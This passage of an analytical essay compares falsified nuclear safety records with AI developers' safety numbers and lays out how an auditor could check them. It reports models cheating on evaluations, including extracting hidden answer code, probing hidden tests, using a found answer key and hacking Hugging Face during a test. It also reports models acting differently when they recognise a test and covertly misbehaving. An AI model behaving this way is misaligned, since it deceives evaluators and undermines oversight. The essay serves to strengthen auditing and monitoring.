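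The objection therefore holds for Sellafield and mostly holds for Hamaoka. It doesn't hold for Tsuruga, and at Le Creusot it applies only to parts whose original test results are missing or false. How much a trace to "raw data" can catch also depends on what the auditor counts as raw. At Sellafield, the auditor would have had to go back to the pellet, and at Hamaoka to every wave that Chubu calculated, including those it never intended to show anyone.

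Repeating measurements is the most general remedy, but it also has limits. Sandia could use its new infiltration models to test the rates, but not to establish whether USGS staff had told the truth about their work. The Le Creusot forge can't repeat a test on steel that it cut off and discarded in 1980. A laboratory may be able to test a similar part, or the operator may have to calculate whether the component would be safe with the least favourable properties.

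### What an audit trail adds

Good records make falsification harder because a dishonest person has to make more of them agree. If the gauge at Sellafield had written its readings directly to a log that operators couldn't edit, a worker who falsified readings in a spreadsheet would have had to falsify the log as well. At Hamaoka, automatically numbering every calculation would have drawn attention to the discarded ones, because an auditor who received waves 1,461 to 1,480 would surely ask about the first 1,460. The NRA could also have required Chubu to submit the conditions for its 20 waves before calculating any of them, so that staff had no extra waves to choose from.

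Records also determine what investigators can prove afterwards. The committee at Chubu reached findings on 208 assessments because enough evidence survived. The 17 it could not decide may be better or worse than the rest. Chubu could not establish which people and departments had taken part. The people who overwrote the data would have gained far less by it if the company had kept earlier versions under separate control, as SKB's instructions require for its central data store.

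Reliable records also benefit honest scientists. If USGS had kept them for the infiltration work, DOE might have been able to defend the rates without paying Sandia to rebuild the models.

An audit trail has little value when everyone who keeps it takes part in the deception, or when nobody outside the team understands it. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told The Japan News that the ground motion data required such specialised expertise that Chubu may have lacked internal oversight of it. A generalist auditor would have had the same difficulty. She could have confirmed that there were 20 waves and that the chosen one was closest to the average, but she would have missed the deception because the calculation itself was correct.

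Chubu has promised to strengthen its internal whistleblowing system as part of an improvement plan described in CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. This may not help much if the reports go to the same managers, since senior managers dismissed the earlier warnings. Outside auditors could ask to see internal complaints about the data before they choose which values to trace. An auditor who had read the 2019 complaint would have known to recalculate the seismic waves four years before the NRA approved them.

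## The numbers AI developers report and who can check them

The NRA could refuse to let Chubu restart its reactors. AI developers also publish numbers as evidence of safety, but they mostly decide for themselves what to test, what to report and when to release a model. They usually hold the only complete records behind the numbers. In several cases since 2024, a developer or tester has rechecked the records or the test itself and found that a published number was wrong or depended on a choice few readers knew about.

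### From safety cases to system cards

Several groups of researchers proposed in 2024 that AI developers should write safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI, a leading developer, took up the idea in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

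Developers routinely publish less ambitious documents. With a new model they release a system card, which reports the model's test results and safety measures. Anthropic, another leading developer, also writes Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose.

This evidence includes several kinds of number. Evaluation scores, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, come from tests run under stated conditions. Misbehaviour rates measure how often a model does something it shouldn't. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards, so if the developer decides that a model falls short of it, the promise doesn't require those safeguards. Other numbers come from people who take the same tests for comparison or estimate how difficult a task is.

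To produce a score, a tester gives the model a task and keeps a transcript, the full record of the run, including the model's outputs and tool use. A scorer (a program, another model or a person) grades the transcript as a pass or a fail. An analyst then combines hundreds of these results into one figure.

A reported figure can leave out details needed to interpret it. OpenAI reports testing whether its model GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Astra did so in 0 percent of cases, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent without production safeguards. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without those safeguards. The strength of the 0 percent result also depends on the number of runs. If Astra had no violations in 20 independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate would be 14 percent, compared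 with 0.3 percent for no violations in 1,000 runs.

### A mistake in fitting the curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

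Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. METR meant to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results. But METR (2026) explained that March that its code also penalized $\beta^2$, which made every curve flatter than it should have been.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favoured strong models. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks and the test contains few longer ones. With $p$ = 0.8, the formula gives $h = 4\times4^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the horizon is 16 hours. If the penalty lowers $\beta$ to 0.9, the horizon rises to 18.7 hours, although the model's performance has not changed.

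METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, lowering its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In its post, METR doesn't explain how the mistake was found, but an outsider could have found it because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data.

The post also examines choices that aren't mistakes, some of which matter more than the penalty did. Every task needs a human completion time, an input much like a parameter value in a performance assessment. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged their successful times. For others, a researcher estimated the time. According to METR's analysis, 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as eight hours might take two.

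To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the results changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR considers the adjustment very uncertain. Using only the private tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours even though the model's results had improved, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve.

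An outsider can repeat most of this arithmetic but can't check whether most of the tasks are sound, because only 34 of the 228 are public. METR keeps the rest private because a developer could train a model on any it released.

### One set of runs, three horizons

In June, METR's scoring of individual runs made a much larger difference. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

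| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs in which the model used a shortcut leaves no results for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting those runs as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

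METR found the cheating by checking the transcripts behind the scores. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. Any cheating that these checks miss still counts as success, so even the 11.3 hours may be too high, and a reader who has only the pass rates can't tell whether it is.

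### Tests that rejected correct programs

Scorers can also mark honest work as failing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model changes the code, and a program runs tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three people independently checking each one.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised.

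They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). The three original reviewers had evidently missed many of these flaws. Some tests checked for details that the problem description didn't mention. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct program failed if it named the function differently. Other tests covered additional work, such as fixes for three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

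OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Auditing failures also makes overly lenient tests harder to find than other errors, because wrong programs pass them and the problem probably won't be selected.

Scores were also too high because some answers had leaked into training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included information about a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from three developers. All of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, which means their training data included that material. Flawed tests lower a score and leaked answers raise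 it, so nobody can work out a model's real ability from the score alone.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the set's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the set is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

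The best model's pass rate of 80.3 percent is 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers are right. Some of these probably had tests that were too lenient, a flaw the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the set. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can end up "misrepresenting safety cases".

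### From 5 percent errors to 42

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When the set appeared, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that experts had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a new, AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and had people check them thoroughly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that on 12 June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch removed 7 of the 50 problems and corrected 12 more.

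Bad luck in the 2024 sample is an unlikely explanation. If 42 percent of the problems had errors, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one flawed problem about three times in 10,000. The second reviewers probably overlooked most of the errors. If the true rate was already 42 percent and they found 5 percent, they caught about one error in eight, far below the 60 percent that spreadsheet inspectors typically catch. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch added problems after the 2024 review and may have counted smaller errors in the later one. Still, the case is a good example of valid sampling with weak checking.

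Readers have little chance of finding such errors, since Epoch has made only 12 of the 338 remaining problems public. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns 300 of the questions, and has the best access to them of any company whose models the benchmark tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see these questions and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50.

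An earlier dispute about FrontierMath concerned which model was tested. OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch measured closer to 10 percent the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that the first score came from a prerelease version and that the set of problems had also changed. To compare scores, a reader needs to know the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model's weights) and the version of the test.

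### The software around the model

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. A harness, the software that connects a model to a test, gives the model the state of the game and controls what it can remember between moves.

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on these games and looked into the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter adds the two features that OpenAI had enabled. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the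 scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns are useful. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. A safety assessment probably needs the higher score, because finding out what a model could do requires testing it with the features customers will have. An auditor would also ask why Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

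Copying a score without its test conditions can produce a misleading comparison. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch report did the same. Both numbers were correct, but anyone who traced them to ARC Prize would have seen that they weren't comparable.

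Even a correct, fully documented score may be a poor predictor of an AI system's behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, makes this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The same issue arises under EPA's rule for WIPP, where it is called representativeness.

### What outsiders have been allowed to see

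Testers outside a company can produce their own transcripts if the company lets them use the model. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also shared some internal incidents and answered a questionnaire about its main claims. METR could therefore trace its own scores to the transcripts, but it depended on OpenAI for information about what happened inside the company.

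METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

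Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several reviews of the company's own Risk Reports by METR, an outside group, over the previous year. Unlike an evaluation, which starts from the model, such a review starts from the company's argument. It can reveal a gap in the reasoning, but reviewers can test the numbers only if they can see the evidence behind them.

Investigators got closer to the original records after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood examined the agents' records for a report published in August. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. (The magazine's parent organisation is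 suing OpenAI.)

The three investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The same problem will arise in any large audit of AI transcripts. An AI can read every record, but an auditor still needs to measure how many errors it misses.

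### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose the access they received, and have no other significant business with the company. OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

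Anthropic began giving a METR team access to internal information in October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff can see nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team sees, except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication but can require METR to black out information in categories agreed beforehand. This seems better than a general right of approval, because METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion even if some of the evidence has to stay secret.

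Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is less independent of the company. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will also pay for the work directly. An arrangement like this conflicts with the letter's condition on other business.

OpenAI named four assessors in November. The table combines the accounts in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones.

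| Assessor | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; OpenAI may withhold material and chooses the staff |
| Goodfire | Models during training | Work at OpenAI, mainly for its own researchers, with some publication |
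| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed access; narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Transluce's work comes closest to an audit of reported numbers because it examines OpenAI's own evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well those evaluations capture the behaviour they are meant to measure. But if OpenAI decides which documents Transluce may open, Transluce can't draw a random sample from a complete list of documents.

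OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He appears to be right, since the assessors need OpenAI to select the employees they question, and OpenAI's own employees don't.

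### What the law can reach

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can change them. The legal powers that exist in December 2026 differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company can demand the records behind a summary.

The European Union has the strongest of these powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which can include underlying records. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, possibly with access to source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

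Developers can sign an EU code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The regulator can compare these samples with the scores, but finding no errors in five is still compatible with an error rate of 45 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes the rule much more useful. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

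California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on summaries. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents but must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could recover a redacted passage, but the transcripts behind it may no longer exist. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both California's law and the EU's AI Act.

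New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same approach, so it will also produce mainly summaries. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. These audits could cover the underlying records, but only if auditors test the evidence as well as check that a company followed its own procedures.

OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, and promises to support state laws until then (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House in September. They agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord doesn't give the public or a regulator a legal right to any records, so what an auditor sees depends on its contract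 with the company.

Investigators may obtain more information than any of the disclosure rules require. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI companies and can demand documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case continues, a court could order OpenAI to hand over its internal records of those incidents, including records it never summarised for anyone.

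## What an audit of an AI developer's safety case would examine

A court, regulator or embedded evaluator that obtains a developer's records still has to decide what to check in them. Published proposals cover parts of this task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much access auditors need and recommends that they repeat a sample of a developer's own evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes what the record of a test run should contain. The audit design below borrows from both, but the order of its links and the comparisons with nuclear audits are inferences from the cases already described.

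In a hypothetical safety case, a developer claims that its new coding agent almost never exceeds its permissions. The system card lists 3 prohibited actions in 2,000 test runs, a rate of 0.15 percent. Another of the developer's models scored the runs. The developer had promised extra safeguards if the rate reached 0.5 percent. Because the rate was lower, it released the agent without them. An auditor has to find out whether 3 is the correct number of prohibited actions.

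### Nine links from the claim to the decision

| Link | Record that should exist | How to test it | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence in the safety case, with a reference to one table | Ask what the sentence says beyond the number | EPA called WIPP's releases ten times below the limits, but its figures supported this at only one of two limits |
| Table | The score of every run, with a run number | Recount the 3 and the 2,000 | An SKB table gave a maximum below its own 5th percentile |
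| Analysis script | The version that produced the table | Run it on made-up scores with a known answer | EPA told DOE to correct a parameter that the code didn't read |
| Scorer | Its version and instructions, and its input and decision for each run | Compare its scores with those of people who haven't seen them | EPA found no comparison of Sandia's updated chemical database with measurements |
| Transcripts | A complete log of each run that staff can't edit | Read a random sample | Reviewers traced copper losses to a delivery form but not to the balance |
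| Excluded or repeated runs | A list of every run started, with a reason for each exclusion | Compare the list with computing bills | Chubu calculated many seismic waves and submitted only its chosen 20 |
| Prompts and tools | All instructions, tools, limits and filters | Rebuild a few runs from the records | SKB lost the details of a growth medium used on two copper coupons |
| Checkpoint | A fingerprint of the tested weights and of the deployed ones | Compare the fingerprints, or the answers of the two models | SKB's modellers began with preliminary values that somebody later had to match with the final ones |
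| Decision rule | The limit, and the date when the developer fixed it | Compare that date with the date of the first results | SKB rewrote an instruction to match what its staff had already done |

An audit would examine the claim first, because an accurate number may not support the claim it is cited for. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often. The score therefore would not support a developer's claim that its agent follows policy. "Almost never" in the invented safety case has a similar problem. Even if the 0.15 percent rate is right, a customer who gives the agent 10,000 similar tasks should expect about 15 prohibited actions.

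Rerunning the analysis script on the developer's scores would repeat any mistake in the script, so the auditor should also test it on other inputs. She can change one score from clean to prohibited and check whether the total rises to 4. She can also run the script on simulated results for which she knows the answer. Simulated results could have exposed the penalty that distorted METR's time horizons, because the fitted curves would have been flatter than those used to generate the data.

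### Testing the scorer

SSM (2012) reviewed the documentation and quality assurance for the 22 computer codes behind SKB's safety assessment to determine whether the codes were suitable for the analyses and could produce accurate results. Both criteria apply to a scorer. A scorer that reliably detects deleted files, for example, may still be unsuitable if the developer's list of prohibited actions includes reading other people's passwords.

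Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the scorer received, the instructions it followed and what it decided. Without this, an auditor can see that a run passed but not why. They list two scoring faults that made models look less capable than they were. A bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict tolerances in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, led to one of 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In a safety case, a low score can keep a model under a capability threshold, so the developer has less reason to question it than it might if the score were used in marketing.

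Faults in the tasks can be just as serious. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 τ-Bench Airline tasks. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, then used AI judges and checked each question by hand. Removing the 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies an average of only about 1.6 percent on the removed tasks. The correction therefore almost entirely favoured the agents, as one would expect from a search that began with failures. Such a search, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, could easily miss tasks that were too lenient, so an auditor should also check the tasks that agents passed.

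If the scorer is an AI model, the developer has to keep the exact version. A name such as "our latest model" could refer to a different model a month later, and the auditor could no longer tell whether a score changed because of the transcript or the scorer.

### Missing runs, hidden settings and the wrong model

The auditor also needs a list of runs that the developer started but didn't report. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as runs where a server crashed. But suppose the agent's true rate of prohibited actions is 0.3 percent, or an average of 6 in 2,000 runs. A single batch of 2,000 will have 3 or fewer about 15 percent of the time. If the developer runs five batches and reports only the best, the chance rises to 56 percent. Every transcript in the reported batch would be genuine, as the seismic waves at Hamaoka were. Computing bills are a useful check because somebody outside the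 test team usually keeps them. If they show enough use for 10,000 runs and the developer reported 2,000, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 8,000.

Recording the prompts and tools is hard because the benchmark, the developer's software and the model provider may each add instructions, so no single file necessarily contains everything the model saw. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, reports that one agent's prompt was supposed to include a few examples of how to do such tasks, but some of the examples came from the test itself. The researchers discovered this when they analysed the logs after the evaluation, and they removed the agent from their analysis. If they had looked only at its score, they could have credited the agent with ability when the leaked examples had helped it.

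The simplest record of the checkpoint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of weights that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash doesn't show whether customers get the same weights with different instructions or filters, so the auditor has to compare those as well. Brundage and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the file, in which the auditor builds a statistical signature of the audited model and checks whether the deployed model matches it. For example, she could ask both models the same question many times and compare how often each gives a particular answer. If one gives it 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, she needs about 400 answers from each to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

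The date of the decision rule matters because a developer that has seen its results can choose a limit it has already met. Baldwin and Hicks could identify SKB's late change to its instruction only because the revision history recorded it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. Developers could do the same for their own tests by depositing the limit, the list of prohibited actions, the number of runs and the grounds for exclusion with an outside party. This would be much stronger evidence of when the rule was set than a date in the developer's own files.

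### Reading the clean runs again

Suppose that these checks find nothing wrong in the invented case. The auditor confirms the 3 reported violations by reading them. She then draws 100 runs at random from the 1,997 that the scorer called clean, reads them herself and finds 2 prohibited actions that the scorer missed. Her estimate of the true rate is

$$\frac{3 + 1{,}997\times\frac{2}{100}}{2{,}000} \approx 2.1\%$$

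or about 14 times the published figure. The sample is small, so the 95 percent range is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 7 percent. She already knows that 0.15 percent is too low, because she has seen five violations, but she can't yet say that the rate was above the developer's limit of 0.5 percent.

A clean sample wouldn't have helped the developer much either. Finding no misses in 100 runs would still be compatible with 57 misses among the 1,997, and so with a total rate of 3 percent. If the auditor wants to confirm that the true count is no more than double the published one, she has to rule out four or more misses. The chance that $n$ random draws avoid all of four misses is approximately

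$$\left(1-\frac{n}{1{,}997}\right)^4$$

which falls to 5 percent at about 1,050. She would have to read more than half of the clean runs and find nothing. If she recognises only 80 percent of violations, she needs about 1,300. If she recognises fewer than 53 percent, even reading every run isn't enough.

An auditor checking a claim about rare events generally needs more than a random sample of runs. She has to rescore every run with an independent scorer or pick the runs most likely to contain violations, and ideally she does both.

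To continue the example, she has another company's model read all 1,997 clean runs. It flags 150. She reads these and confirms 30 violations, including the 2 she had already found. With the 3 that the developer's scorer caught, that makes 33, or 1.65 percent, well over the limit. She then reads 100 random runs from the 1,847 that neither model flagged and finds no violations. At 95 percent confidence, the 1,847 runs contain at most 53 violations, so the total is between 33 and 86, or about 1.7 to 4.3 percent. The developer's scorer therefore caught at most one violation in eleven.

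As with a spot check, reading suspicious runs can prove that the agent reached the developer's limit, and ten confirmed violations would have been enough to prove it. Only the random sample provides evidence about the runs that did not look suspicious.

The auditor could instead run the 2,000 tests again, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This would check whether the developer carried out the evaluation as it said, but it is a poor way to check the count of 3 violations. Unlike a sorption value recorded in a database, an AI model's behaviour varies between runs, so if a second batch produced 11 violations, the difference could still plausibly be chance. If she used the developer's scorer, it would probably miss most of the violations again and give another count close to 3.

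### What machine readers miss

Reading 350 transcripts is feasible if each takes 20 minutes, but some take far longer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per task. A person would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

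An auditor therefore has to decide which transcripts to read, and often which parts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs with error messages, runs that came close to a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones is also worth a closer look. To cover more transcripts, the guide suggests reading only the start and end of some. That is reasonable for getting to know a data set but would be risky in an audit of prohibited actions, because an agent could do something forbidden in the middle and finish normally.

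Mohl and colleagues tested how well AI models can find flaws in a benchmark by reading transcripts. They wrote scanner instructions for four kinds of flaw: leaked answers, broken tools, ambiguous answer formats and tasks that a model can pass by guessing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each acted as the scanner, and five people graded a selection of the transcripts.

The scanners found some real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, a model had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting graph. It read the labels in the plotting code without running anything, which is not visible in the final answer alone.

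The next table shows the share of human-confirmed flaws that each scanner found. The last column gives the share that two scanners would find together if their misses were independent. That column is not from Mohl and colleagues.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either one | Either one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 70% | 42% | 75% | 83% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 59% |
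| Guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% | 96% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 78% |

Using models from two developers seems worthwhile, since for three of the four flaws they did about as well together as independent checkers would. But these percentages are very uncertain. For broken tools, the 95 percent range of the combined figure is 45 to 100 percent. More flags also mean more false alarms, and only 15 percent of the transcripts that either scanner flagged for broken tools had the flaw. In CORE-Bench, for example, one of the scanners often treated missing packages as a fault, even though setting up the software is part of the task.

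The true detection rates may be lower. The people who graded the final test could see the scanners' output, which makes it easier to confirm what a scanner found than to notice what both scanners missed. People graded the earlier development set without seeing that output. GPT-5.4 found only 53 percent of the leaked answers there, compared with 70 percent in the final test, even though the researchers had refined the scanners on the development set. The two sets contained different tasks, so this isn't conclusive, but an auditor would be wise to have people grade the transcripts before seeing the scanners' results.

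Human grading is also an imperfect standard. Mohl and colleagues report reasonable disagreements among their graders and suspect that the graders missed some flaws. They therefore assume that people catch 80 percent of violations and scanners 50 percent. On that basis, ruling out a 5 percent violation rate takes about 75 clean transcripts read by people or 120 by a scanner. The same formula gives about 750 and 1,200 for the invented developer's limit of 0.5 percent.

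Measuring the scanner's own detection rate is harder still, because the auditor needs enough real violations to test it on. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, people have to read about 1,000 to find that many. To reduce the work, Mohl and colleagues had people read up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, then weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. The auditor in the invented example used the same approach. She could also plant known violations, as Mohl and colleagues did while developing their scanners, though they excluded these from the final test.

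### When the model recognises the test

Unlike rock, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and similar cases. It cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16 percent of runs in a test of destructive coding, and less than 1 percent of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but when OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it misbehaved covertly more often.

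Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use:

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer claims it will scheme in no more than 10 percent of real use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25 percent. The claim is then false, even though the test result seemed to support it.

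To find the differential between a model's behaviour in tests and its behaviour elsewhere, the auditor has to give it the same tasks in both settings and compare the results. More runs of the same test can't reveal the differential. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that two models can have the same average score even though one behaves the same everywhere and the other behaves differently in tests. The scorer must treat both sets of results alike, or a difference in scoring will look like a difference in behaviour.

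She also shouldn't simply compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The tasks that prompt such mentions may be unusual in other ways, and a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

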